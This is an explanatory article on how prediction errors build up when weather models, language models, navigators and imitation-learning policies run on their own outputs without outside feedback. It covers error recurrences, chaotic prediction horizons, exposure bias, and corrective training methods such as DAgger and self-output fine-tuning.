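# Error accumulation in AI predictors without feedback from the outside world

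## What does it mean for a predictor to run without outside feedback?

A navigator out of sight of land can estimate the ship's position by dead reckoning, which means advancing the last known position along the chart by the ship's course and speed. *Dead Reckoning*, a chapter of a manual for ships' navigators, gives the example of a ship that has a known position at 0800 and steers 095° at 15 knots. The navigator measures 15 nautical miles along that line and marks the 0900 position there, without allowing for wind, current or steering error. At 0900 the navigator measures the next stretch from that mark, even if the ship is somewhere else. Eventually the navigator uses a lighthouse or a satellite signal to get a fix, a position obtained by observation, which is usually some distance from the estimate.

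Error accumulation is the build-up of such discrepancies in a predictor that gets no check against the world. A predictor here is any system that outputs a future state, the next item in a sequence, or an unknown label. Examples include the navigator with a chart, a weather model, a language model, and a program that sorts loan applications. Ground truth is what actually happened or is actually correct, as observed or checked independently of the predictor. For the navigator, it is the ship's real position. Outside feedback is information about the ground truth that reaches the predictor and does not come from its own output, such as the fix. The one-step error is the error in one hour's reckoning from a correct starting point. A rollout is a chain of hourly marks, each measured from the one before, and its horizon is the number of hours it must cover.

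A navigator uses a fix both to correct the plotted position and to measure the error in the method. The navigator drops the old estimate and draws the next course line from the fix. Dividing the distance between the estimate and the fix by the hours since the last reset gives a rate of drift, which the navigator applies to later estimates until the next fix. That distance combines the effects of current, wind, compass error and steering error, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Feedback to an AI system can similarly correct the state from which the next prediction starts, or correct the predictor itself.

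With no fix in prospect, the navigator can still put a limit on the error by assuming the worst. The manual takes a satellite fix accurate to 0.5 nautical miles and supposes that all other sources of error together add at most 2 miles an hour. The ship then lies within 2.5 miles of its mark after one hour and within 4.5 miles after two. Some of the errors may cancel, but the manual has the navigator plan for the case in which they all add. (Error in other systems can grow far faster than this straight line, or stop growing, depending on what each step does to the error it inherits.)

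Between fixes the navigator runs open loop, meaning without outside feedback. With fixes the loop is closed, because the navigator's estimate decides the steering, the steering moves the ship, and the fix shows where the ship went. Control engineers use the terms in much this way. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online companion to a control textbook, calls systems closed loop if they connect in a cycle and open loop when something breaks the cycle. Some forecasting software swaps the terms. In MathWorks' *Time Series Forecasting Using Deep Learning*, open-loop forecasting means collecting the true value after each step and using it as the next input. Elsewhere MathWorks suggests running a network open-loop through the known data and then switching it to closed-loop mode to predict onward. In that usage, closing the loop means feeding the model's output straight back as its input, without feedback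 from the outside world.

### From one step to many

Many AI predictors learn to make one short step and then make long forecasts by repeating it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs such a model, AIFS, as Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues describe in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). AIFS takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart and outputs the next one. Write x for a snapshot based on observations, x̂ for a predicted one and f for the model. A forecast that starts at hour 0 then begins like this:

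x̂(6) = f( x(−6), x(0) )

x̂(12) = f( x(0), x̂(6) )

x̂(18) = f( x̂(6), x̂(12) )

From the third step on, both input snapshots are the model's own predictions. In the notation of *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026), the number of steps K is the forecast horizon Δt divided by the step length δt. AIFS uses six-hour steps, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

A weather model feeds only some of its outputs back in as inputs. Temperature and wind return as inputs. The model also outputs runoff and cloud cover, which meteorologists call diagnostic variables, but it does not read them back, so errors in them do not affect later steps. A few inputs, such as the time of day and the shape of the land, stay correct however long the run lasts. The rain model in *A Diffusion-Based Framework for High-Resolution Precipitation Forecasting over CONUS* (2025) forecasts one hour at a time. At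 each step, its prediction takes the place of the latest radar observation, the older observations shift back, and the process repeats out to 12 hours.

Language models produce text in the same manner, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is autoregressive generation, in which each item depends on the model's earlier outputs. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write the probability of a whole response r₁ … r_L to a prompt p as a product:

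P(r₁ … r_L | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(r_L | p, r₁ … r_{L−1})

By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over sequences can be written as a product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Errors therefore come from slightly wrong estimates of these probabilities, not from predicting one token at a time.

Training usually differs from use. The standard training method is teacher forcing, which Bachmann and Nagarajan credit to Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989). The model receives the real history, predicts the next item, and is scored. It then receives the real history again for the following item, whatever it predicted. A navigator would be training this way if an instructor supplied the ship's true position every hour and marked each hour's reckoning separately. *High-Fidelity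 Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning* (2026), on simulated car crashes, points out that this method prevents errors from accumulating during training, which keeps the updates to the model stable. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), on video generation, adds that it lets training run in parallel. The drawback is that the model trains on real histories but in use must rely on histories it generated itself, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias.

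A long forecast can be made without a rollout. The crash paper also describes a one-shot model that maps the starting state to every later state in a single pass. The model never takes its own output as input, so an error at one step doesn't carry over to the next. The forecast is still open loop because nothing observed after the start can correct it.

A model can also fail on a long output without accumulating errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small puzzle to show this. It uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central start and the goal at the end of one arm. The model must write out the path from start to goal. Under teacher forcing, it is given the correct path so far, and once that path is on an arm, the next node is the other end of the only edge leading outward. The model can therefore fit nearly all the training data by looking up edges. Only the choice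 of arm requires planning, and once the model has learned to look up edges, little training signal remains to teach it to plan. A Transformer and a Mamba model trained this way both failed on new graphs of the same type. Such a model goes wrong at a single step, the choice of arm, even though everything before it is correct, and checking later steps more often would not help.

### Three ways to lose contact with the ground truth

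In a rollout, the predictor takes its own output as input within a single run. The model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) don't change, so the error is in the current state. One good correction to that state removes the error, at least until the next steps add more.

A predictor's output can also become training data. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) mentions in a footnote that the texts a language model learns from can be generated by another model instead of written by people. Errors in those texts can pass into the new model's parameters, where they can affect every run, even one that starts from correct input. Over several generations, models trained this way can lose variety and accuracy, which is known as model collapse.

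A model loses outside feedback during training when its own outputs become the targets with no independent check on them. Using its outputs as inputs does not by itself remove that feedback. After 260,000 training steps on single six-hour forecasts, ECMWF trains AIFS for about 7,900 more on rollouts that lengthen gradually to 72 hours. In these rollouts the model forecasts from its own predictions, but ECMWF still scores the results against analyses, which are reconstructions of the atmosphere that draw on observations. The training in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) also ends with rollouts, of up to eight steps, and its targets also come from outside the model.

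Finally, the predictor can stay fixed while the world changes. This can cause errors even if the predictor's outputs never become its inputs. A spam filter trained on last year's mail classifies real messages every day, but senders change their methods, and if no one reports its mistakes, the filter keeps applying last year's rules. A navigator's drift correction can also go out of date, since the current measured at the 1300 fix may have changed with the tide by 1600. A single system can have several of these problems at once, as when a language model with old training data writes a long answer about recent events.

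### What counts as outside feedback

One way to decide whether information is outside feedback is to ask whether it would have been different if the truth had been different but the predictor's outputs had stayed the same. A thermometer reading would have been. So would the result of running code that a language model has written, since whether the code returns the required value doesn't depend on what the model expected. Labels that arrive late also count. A bank may learn two years after a loan decision whether the borrower repaid, which is too late to help with that loan but can correct the predictor for later ones.

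A model that rereads its own answer gets no outside feedback, because its parameters and the text are the same and no new information has come in. Rereading may still be worth doing, just as a navigator who adds up a column twice can catch an arithmetic mistake, but repeating the sum can't reveal that a current has moved the ship. Bachmann and Nagarajan mention two methods together: software that verifies each step and backtracks after an error, and models that give themselves feedback. The software provides outside feedback only if its checks rely on something other than the model's judgement.

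One version of the rain model reads its own last output along with the matching hour of a forecast from HRRR, a physics-based American weather model. The forecast comes from outside the rain model and may well improve the result, but it cannot replace an observation, because HRRR's forecast for hour six would be the same whatever the weather at hour six turned out to be. Ground truth is itself often an estimate. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* scores its model against an analysis product "as ground truth", and the navigator's satellite fix is uncertain by half a mile. Such estimates can still be used to check a predictor, provided that their errors do not come from the predictor.

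The feedback also has to change the estimate. On 8 September 1923 the destroyer *Delphy* was leading a squadron down the Californian coast. Shore stations then took radio bearings by turning a loop antenna until a ship's signal was loudest, which gave two possible directions, 180 degrees apart (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2023). According to the Santa Barbara Maritime Museum's *Honda Disaster*, the bearings put the squadron north-west of the channel it was aiming for. Hunter, who was doing the reckoning, distrusted the new technology. Instead of correcting his estimate, he flipped the bearings to agree with the speed he had worked out from the turns of the propellers. At 9 p.m. the *Delphy* turned east in thick fog, and several destroyers went aground. A first-person account in the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Honda Point Disaster* (1958) reads, "I was convinced the station was wrong. But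 they were right." According to the Navy Department Library's *Memorandum Concerning the Honda Disaster* (1931), the court of inquiry found no fault with the bearings and blamed the men who interpreted them.

### Two meanings of error

People who say that error accumulates may mean either that the prediction gets further from the true state or that the chance of a completely correct sequence falls. One can get worse while the other improves.

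*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a language model is given a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. In an invented example, the numbers are 10, 20, 30 and 40, but the model adds 21 instead of 20 at the second turn. Its totals are 10, 31, 61 and 101 instead of 10, 30, 60 and 100, so every total from the second turn on is 1 too high. If the model also adds 39 instead of 40 at the fourth turn, its final total is 100, which is correct. The run still counts as a failure under what the paper calls task accuracy, which requires that there be no mistake at any turn. Step accuracy measures whether each update was right given the total before it, and by that measure the model got two of the four turns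 right.

If each token has a probability ε of being wrong when all earlier tokens are correct, a response of L tokens is entirely correct with a probability of about (1 − ε)^L. Bachmann and Nagarajan 
calculate that with a 0.01 chance of error per token, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is more than 0.86. This chance rises with length because there are more tokens to get right, even though the error rate is the same for early and late tokens. The calculation doesn't measure how serious the errors are. It also assumes that exactly one response is correct, which is true for a running total but not for a summary or an essay, where many wordings are acceptable and a later sentence can correct an earlier mistake.

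Which meaning is useful depends on the predictor. Forecasters measure distance because no weather model gets the temperature exactly right at every point of its grid, so the probability of a perfect forecast is zero from the first step. Distance makes little sense for a mathematical proof, since one false line makes the proof invalid. A tolerance connects the two meanings by turning a distance into a yes-or-no question. The navigator's error circle is a distance, for example, and the crew checks whether it touches a shoal.

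## How fast does error grow, and when does it stay bounded?

A short formula shows when error grows linearly, as in the navigator's worst case, and when it grows faster or levels off.

Suppose that one number x, such as a temperature, describes the state. The true next state is g(x) and the model's prediction is f(x). The error e(t) is the predicted value x̂(t) minus the true value x(t), so after one more step

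e(t+1) = f(x̂(t)) − g(x(t)) = [f(x̂(t)) − f(x(t))] + [f(x(t)) − g(x(t))]

The bracket on the right is the one-step error ε. The bracket on the left is the gap between running the model from the wrong state and running it from the right one. While e(t) is small, this gap is about a·e(t), where a is the slope of f, the change in its output per unit change in its input. This gives the recurrence

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + ε

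If the model starts from the exact state and a and ε never change, the error after n steps is ε(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). With ε = 1, three values of a give these errors:

| Steps | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 40 | 7,344 |

The one-step error is the same in every column, so a test of single predictions would rate the three models equally.

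If |a| is below 1, each step shrinks the old error before adding a new one. For example, a forecast of a cooling cup of coffee that starts 10 degrees too hot still ends at room temperature. The error settles near ε/(1−a). With ε = 1 and a = 0.8, this limit is 5, where each step removes a fifth of the error, which is 1, and adds 1 back. The limit rises steeply as a approaches 1. For a = 0.99 it is 100, and the error is still only 63 after 100 steps, so a short test could easily fail to show that the error is bounded.

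Dead reckoning has a = 1, since moving one hourly mark a mile east moves all the later marks a mile east. The error from a constant bias therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. Independent random errors partly cancel, and because their variances add, the typical size of their total grows as the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps, a bias of 1 per step has produced an error of 100, while random errors of typical size 1 have produced about 10. A bias a tenth as large as the random errors contributes about as much error as they do by step 100, and more after that. In a long run, it can therefore be worth removing a small bias before a much larger random error.

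Once a exceeds 1, the error grows exponentially and the oldest mistakes matter most. In the last column of the table, the very first one-step error accounts for about a sixth of the total after 40 steps. (A negative a makes the inherited error change sides at each step. With a = −1 and a constant ε of 1, the error goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never builds up.)

### Walking in circles

A person trying to walk straight without a landmark has to judge each step's direction from the last. To test how well people can do this, Souman, Frissen and colleagues (2009), in *Walking Straight into Circles*, used GPS to track volunteers who tried to keep a straight course through unfamiliar country for several hours. The sites were the Bienwald forest in Germany and the Sahara in Tunisia (Max Planck Society, *Walking in circles*, 2009). Three volunteers walked in the desert (Yong, *Do lost people really go round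 in circles?*, 2009), and others walked blindfolded across a large field.

The volunteers walked in sunshine, under cloud or at night, and kept to a straight path only when they could see the sun or moon. According to Science News' *How to walk in circles without really trying*, people without these cues walked in straight stretches broken by occasional loops.

One possible explanation is that walkers set the direction of each step by the one before, so a = 1 in the recurrence for their heading. If each step turns a walker about 1 degree to the left or right at random, the heading is typically 10 degrees off after 100 steps and 90 degrees off after 8,100. A constant turn of 1 degree to the left would instead produce a circle every 360 steps. Occasional loops look more like the result of random turns than of a constant one, although the desert sample was only three people. The sun provides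 outside feedback about heading but not position, so a walker who can see it may still drift to one side but won't circle back to the start.

### Inertial navigation

An inertial navigation system does dead reckoning with sensors inside the vehicle. Accelerometers measure acceleration, gyroscopes measure rotation, and a computer adds up the acceleration to get velocity and the velocity to get position. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant bias b, the velocity error after time t is bt. The velocity error adds up over time to a position error of ½bt². *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a US Air Force Academy course text, sets an exercise with a bias of 0.02 m/s², about a five-hundredth of gravity. The position is 36 metres off after a minute and, by the same formula, 3.6 kilometres off after ten.

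Another part of the exercise adds a position fix every 30 seconds. In the first 30 seconds the error reaches 9 metres. If the fix resets only the position, the velocity error of 0.6 m/s remains, and the error reaches 27 metres by the end of the second interval and 45 by the end of the third. The fix has to correct the velocity as well. Navigation systems commonly do this with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a measurement according to how uncertain each is.

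Over longer periods, gravity limits the error even without a fix. *Inertial Navigation* (King, 1998) explains this with a system whose accelerometers sit on a platform that motors keep level. Because the Earth is round, the platform has to tilt to stay level as it travels, so the system turns it at a rate of v/R, the calculated velocity divided by the Earth's radius. If the calculated velocity is too high, the platform tilts too far. The accelerometers then measure a small part of gravity, which acts against the false acceleration.

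Write y for the position error. The platform's tilt is y/R, the accelerometer picks up −g·y/R from gravity, and so the error accelerates at

y″ = b − (g/R)·y

A pendulum under a constant sideways push obeys the same equation. Starting from zero, the solution is y = (b/ω²)(1 − cos ωt), with ω² = g/R. The error swings out and back with a period of 2π√(R/g), about 84.4 minutes. Engineers call this design Schuler tuning after Maximilian Schuler, who published the theory in 1923. For the bias of 0.02 m/s², the two formulas give:

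| Time | ½bt² | With gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 36 m | 36 m |
| 10 minutes | 3.6 km | 3.4 km |
| 42.2 minutes | 64 km | 26 km |
| 84.4 minutes | 256 km | 0 |

*Inertial Sensor Performance Revisited* (Blum, 2023) compares both formulas with a fuller solution that includes the Earth's rotation. The simple formula is good for up to about ten minutes and the pendulum formula for about four hours. After that, the rotation changes the size of the swings and can reverse their direction. USAFA recommends measuring drift for at least 85 minutes, because the slope over a shorter run depends on which part of the swing the run covers.

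Gravity reverses the error without shrinking it, much as a = −1 does in the recurrence, so some kinds of error still grow. Random accelerometer noise keeps adding new oscillations, and nothing damps the old ones. In Blum's pendulum formulas, the variance from this noise grows in proportion to time, so the typical error grows as the square root of time. A constant gyroscope error keeps tilting the platform, so the position error oscillates around a steadily rising line. King calculates that a gyroscope drifting by 0.01 degrees an hour puts the position off by about 0.7 nautical miles after one hour. He gives 0.6 nautical miles as the typical standard for a "good" system of the time.

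Gravity amplifies errors in height. It weakens slightly with altitude, so if the calculated height is too great, the computer subtracts too little gravity from the accelerometer reading. That leaves a false upward acceleration, which raises the calculated height further. The height error z follows z″ = (2g/R)·z, so it grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(R/2g), or 9.5 minutes. A navigation text hosted by SatSleuth gives the same figure. An error of 1 metre becomes about 280 metres in an hour. Many systems use a barometric altimeter to prevent this.

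### Many variables at once

Position, velocity and tilt errors feed into one another, so a single number a cannot describe them. A table of slopes, the Jacobian, takes its place. The entry in row i and column j is the change in output i per unit change in input j. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* derives the recurrence in this form for weather models, where the state may contain millions of numbers. The model's prediction is the true next state plus a mistake that depends on the state, f(x) = g(x) + ε(x). The slopes add in the same way, which gives

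e(t) ≈ (J_g + J_ε)·e(t−1) + ε(t)

J_g is the Jacobian of the true dynamics and describes how the atmosphere itself enlarges or shrinks a small difference. J_ε is the Jacobian of the model's error function and describes how the model's error changes when its input changes. A perfect weather model would have J_ε = 0 and make no one-step errors, but J_g would still enlarge any error in the observations it started from. J_ε can also counteract J_g. Errors may grow more slowly in a model that smooths out small differences than in the atmosphere, but such a model gets the atmosphere's behaviour wrong.

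Over n steps, the total error is the sum of the one-step errors, each multiplied by the Jacobians of every later step. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* notes that in chaotic systems such as weather, the product of these Jacobians typically has a norm above 1. The norm is the largest factor by which the product can stretch any error, so some errors grow while others may shrink. For example, if a system doubles the error in one variable at each step and halves it in another, an initial error of 1 in each becomes 32 in the first and 0.03 in the second after five steps. Almost any real error has a small part in a growing direction, and that part eventually dominates.

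A norm above 1 for a single step doesn't prove that errors will keep growing. Suppose each step halves the errors in two variables, but also adds ten times the second variable's previous error to the first variable's error. If the second variable starts with an error of 1 and the first with none, the first variable's error is 10 after one step, 10 after two, 7.5 after three and about 0.2 after ten. The system is stable, but it would look unstable from the first few steps alone.

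*Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* compares an ordinary rollout with a one-shot forecast of the same final time to measure how much of a forecast's error carries over from earlier steps. The one-shot forecast's error grew much more slowly for both near-ground temperature and the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather.

### How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted

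In a chaotic system, nearby states move apart exponentially on average, even though the states themselves stay within limits. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate:

λ = lim (1/t)·ln( |e(t)| / |e(0)| ), as t → ∞

Here e(0) is a vanishingly small initial difference between two runs of the true system, so λ is a property of that system, not of any model of it. If every step multiplied the difference by the same factor a, λ would be ln a per step. A system with many variables has one exponent for each independent direction. The largest exponent is the one that matters for a long forecast, because errors in that direction outgrow the rest.

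With a perfect model, an initial error e(0) grows to about e(0)·e^(λt). Setting this equal to the largest error a user can tolerate and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t* = (1/λ)·ln( tolerated error / initial error )

The doubling time is ln 2/λ. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest exponent for the atmosphere at about 0.35 to 0.5 per day, so the fastest-growing errors double roughly every 1.5 to 2 days.

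If the error in a temperature forecast starts at 0.1 degrees and doubles every 1.5 days, it reaches 3.2 degrees after five doublings. If 3.2 degrees is the largest tolerable error, the forecast is useful for 7.5 days. Halving the initial error to 0.05 degrees adds only one doubling, or 1.5 days. Reducing it tenfold, to 0.01 degrees, adds about 5 days. To forecast 15 days ahead, forecasters would need to know the starting temperature to within about 0.003 degrees. In dead reckoning, by contrast, halving the hourly error doubles the time before the ship's estimated position is off by a given distance.

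In practice the gain may be smaller still, since errors in small weather features grow faster than errors in large ones. The model's own mistakes also limit it. For a above 1, the recurrence with an initial error gives

e(n) = aⁿ·e(0) + ε·(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

After many steps, a constant one-step error ε has the same effect as an extra initial error of ε/(a−1). In a model with six-hour steps and a doubling time of 1.5 days, error grows by a factor of a = 1.12 per step, so the one-step error has the effect of an initial error about eight times as large. If each step adds 0.1 degrees in the growing direction, that is equivalent to about 0.8 degrees of extra initial error. Reducing the actual initial error from 0.1 to 0.05 degrees then makes almost no difference, and improving the model helps more.

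### When error stops growing

Exponential growth can't continue forever in a system whose states stay within limits. The recurrence applies only to small errors, because the slope at the true state doesn't describe how a large error changes. Eventually the error saturates, meaning that the forecast is no more informative about the true state than a random draw from typical states.

Error saturates at a level set by the spread of typical states. Suppose the temperature on 1 March in some town varies from year to year with a standard deviation σ of 4 degrees. A forecast that no longer has any connection to the true weather, but still varies realistically, is an independent draw from the same distribution. The variance of the difference between two independent draws is σ² + σ², so the root-mean-square error levels off at √2·σ, or 5.7 degrees. A forecaster who gives the long-term average every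 time has an error of σ, or 4 degrees. The horizon formula is meaningless for a tolerance above the saturation level, because the error never reaches that tolerance.

Measured error growth slows well before it stops. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* gives average errors for a version of Aurora, Microsoft's weather model, adapted to the region around Taiwan. For temperature near the ground, the error is 0.60 degrees after 6 hours, 1.06 after 24, 2.14 after 96 and 2.61 after 168. The doubling time is about 22 hours between hours 6 and 24, about three days between hours 24 and 96, and more than ten days after that, so a single exponential doesn't fit these figures. The slowdown is expected as errors approach saturation, although the early growth also includes newly added one-step errors.

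Errors in different variables saturate at different times. Garg and colleagues apply their limit on day-by-day forecasts only to fast-changing weather. Sea surface temperature, soil moisture and snow cover change slowly and stay partly predictable for weeks or months. Other errors have no practical limit. A lost walker's heading can't be worse than random, but the error in a ship's estimated position can keep growing, limited only by the size of the ocean.

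### Losing the trajectory but keeping the statistics

A saturated forecast may still describe the system well. For example, the rule x → 4x(1−x), which turns a number between 0 and 1 into another, is chaotic, and small differences double at each step on average. If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001, the horizon formula gives a gap of 0.1 after about 17 steps, and a few steps later neither run helps predict the other. Yet for nearly every starting value, a long run spends half its steps below 0.5 and a third below 0.25. The two runs end up following different trajectories, or sequences of states, but have the same long-run statistics.

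An imperfect model can get both the trajectory and the long-run statistics wrong. Suppose someone models this system with x → 3.9x(1−x). The model can never produce a value above 0.975, but the real system spends about a tenth of its time above that. A more accurate starting value would keep the model close to the real trajectory for longer, but the model still couldn't produce those higher values.

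The atmosphere's long-run behaviour also stays close to a limited set of states, called an attractor. Garg and colleagues argue that models can learn weather from data because they need to get the dynamics right only near that set. A rollout that stays near the attractor and spends the right share of time in each part of it can give the correct frequency of storms in a typical January, even if it gets the date of every storm wrong.

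The usual error scores don't reward this. After saturation, a model that outputs the long-term average every day scores better than one with realistic weather, even though it never forecasts a storm or a frost. In the example of the town, its error is 4 degrees, compared with 5.7 for the realistic model. Someone deciding whether to cancel a flight next week needs the trajectory, but an engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall needs the statistics, and the model that outputs the average would be useless for that.

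## Why do predictors do worse on their own output than on real data?

In the error recurrence, the one-step error ε is fixed. Developers usually measure ε on real inputs, but a rollout soon runs on the model's own output, where ε can be larger. Suppose a driving program is trained on recordings of a driver who always kept to the middle of the lane. If the car drifts half a metre to the left, the camera shows a view that is not in the recordings. The next steering command is then less reliable and may take the car further left, where the view is even less like the recordings. An error can therefore both carry forward and make the next error larger.

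*Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for TimeMixer, a forecasting model that predicts 96 values at a time and then reads those predictions to produce the next 96. Its error was up to 28.8% higher when it read its own predictions than when it read the real values. Unfamiliar input may not explain the whole gap, because the real values also contain information about what has happened since the forecast began.

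### The cost of one early mistake

The best-known analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The program's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in every state the expert visited. A driving program trained this way still sees the real road at each step, so it has outside feedback about where the car is. But it has no information about the correct action in states the expert never visited.

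Suppose that the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, that each wrong action costs 1, and that the task takes T steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation of the worst case. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy never gets back on track, it loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected cost is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by its probability:

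Σ (T − t + 1) · ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), for t = 1 to T, which is at most min(T, εT²)

Each of the T terms is at most εT, so the sum is at most εT². It also can't exceed T, the total when every step is wrong. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established this quadratic growth.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 and the sum itself is 4.9. About one run in ten contains a mistake, and a run with a mistake loses about half its steps on average. If each mistake cost only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be εT, or 0.1. The difference widens with length:

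| Steps | Each mistake costs one step (εT) | No recovery (the sum) | Upper bound, min(T, εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Quadratic growth does occur in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a formula that Kääriäinen worked out in 2006 for one such case, a program that copies a yes-or-no value from each step to the next and accidentally flips it with probability ε. After one flip, every output is wrong until a second flip corrects the value. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the formula gives 4.7 wrong outputs on average.

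In many tasks, a single mistake does less damage. Ross and colleagues use u for the maximum that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road, the expert steers back within a few steps, so u is small however long the drive is, but on a cliff edge u can be as large as T. The expected extra cost is at most uεT, or 0.5 for u = 5 and the same ε and T. However, ε here is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. A cloned policy may have a much higher error rate there than on the expert's route, because its training data has no examples of the expert recovering from mistakes.

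### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), to train the policy on the states it reaches. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program records each state and the expert's action in it.
2. The program trains a policy to predict those actions.
3. The policy performs the task, and the program records the states it reaches.
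4. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
5. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 many times, the program keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to T. At least one of the resulting policies then has an error rate on the states it visits that is close to the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. This rate may be higher than the original ε, because the policy must handle a greater variety of situations, but the cost grows only in proportion to T if u is small.

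Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space that karts can fall off. The policy was a linear formula that set the steering five times a second from a shrunken 25-by-19-pixel image. A human player supplied the correct steering for about 1,000 images per round. A policy trained only on the player's own laps didn't fall less often as the number of laps grew, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, still led to about two falls a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

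In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert never got into. DAgger's policy also got stuck in early rounds, but it learned to get out from the expert's labels for those positions. The policy covered about 70% of an average stage.

Outside feedback enters at step 4. If the program labelled the new states with its own actions instead, retraining would only reinforce what it already did.

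Expert answers don't help in every task. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for some tasks with S states and T steps, any policy learned from N runs has an expected loss at least on the order of S·T²/N, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do during those runs. Behaviour cloning already achieves this order when the expert is deterministic, meaning it always acts the same way in a given state. In these tasks, a learner that enters a new state knows neither the expert's action nor where any action leads, and it can't easily get back. DAgger's advantage depends on the learner being able to recover. When it can't, doubling the length of the task requires four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. If the learner knows where every action leads and the expert is deterministic, the loss can be kept from growing faster than T^1.5.

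### When recorded data can replace the expert

Bengio and colleagues introduced scheduled sampling in 2015. During training, it randomly replaces some of the real items in the history with the model's own predictions. The target is still the next item in the original recording, so no expert is needed to supply it.

Scheduled sampling can train a model on targets that the model's own substitutions have made wrong. Suppose the training text reads "She was born in Paris, the capital of France", and the model has replaced "Paris" with "Rome". Scheduled sampling would still train the model to continue with "the capital of France", which is false of Rome. DAgger would instead train it on the answer of an expert who had read the altered sentence, "the capital of Italy".

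Recorded labels can take the expert's place if the correct answer doesn't depend on the model's earlier output. Ross and colleagues had a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its reading of the previous letter as a clue. A handwritten "n" is still an "n" even if the program misread the "a" before it, so the existing labels stayed correct. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Using the previous letter as a clue gave 83.6% when the program trained only with correct previous letters, and 85.5% when it trained with DAgger.

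In weather forecasting, too, the observed weather at noon is the right target for a noon forecast, even if the model's 6 a.m. input was slightly wrong.

### Fine-tuning a weather model on its own forecasts

*Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* tests this on the version of Aurora adapted to the region around Taiwan. The study first checked whether Aurora can pick up differences between its own forecasts and real weather. A small classifier had to tell real weather states from one-step forecasts using their embeddings, the lists of numbers into which Aurora's encoder converts them. It was right almost 100% of the time, although the forecasts looked realistic even to an expert. From the second step on, the model therefore receives input that is recognisably different from real weather. But a classifier can use any consistent difference, such as a slight blur, whether or not it harms the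 next forecast.

The difference also grows over a rollout. The study measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of embeddings and is zero when these match. The FID between forecasts and real weather rose from 0.007 after 6 hours to 1.105 after 168. Forecast errors also rose over this period, but errors grow in a chaotic system anyway, so this doesn't prove that unfamiliar input caused the increase.

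A stronger test is to make a model's own forecasts a familiar input and see whether its long forecasts improve. Self-Output Fine-Tuning (SOFT) starts with a model trained on single steps from real weather. A frozen copy of the model makes a one-step forecast, and the model trains to predict the next real state from that forecast, so it learns to correct the errors the copy typically makes. In the tests, this took 50 passes through the training data.

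The table gives the mean absolute error, in degrees, for near-ground temperature after 168 hours. A replay buffer stores the model's earlier forecasts, which serve as starting points for further training.

| Training | Taiwan region | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps only | 3.03 | 5.25 |
| Added rollouts of two steps | 2.90 | 4.83 |
| Added random noise on the input | 2.69 | 5.07 |
| Added replay buffer | 2.73 | 4.57 |
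| Added SOFT | 2.61 | 4.76 |

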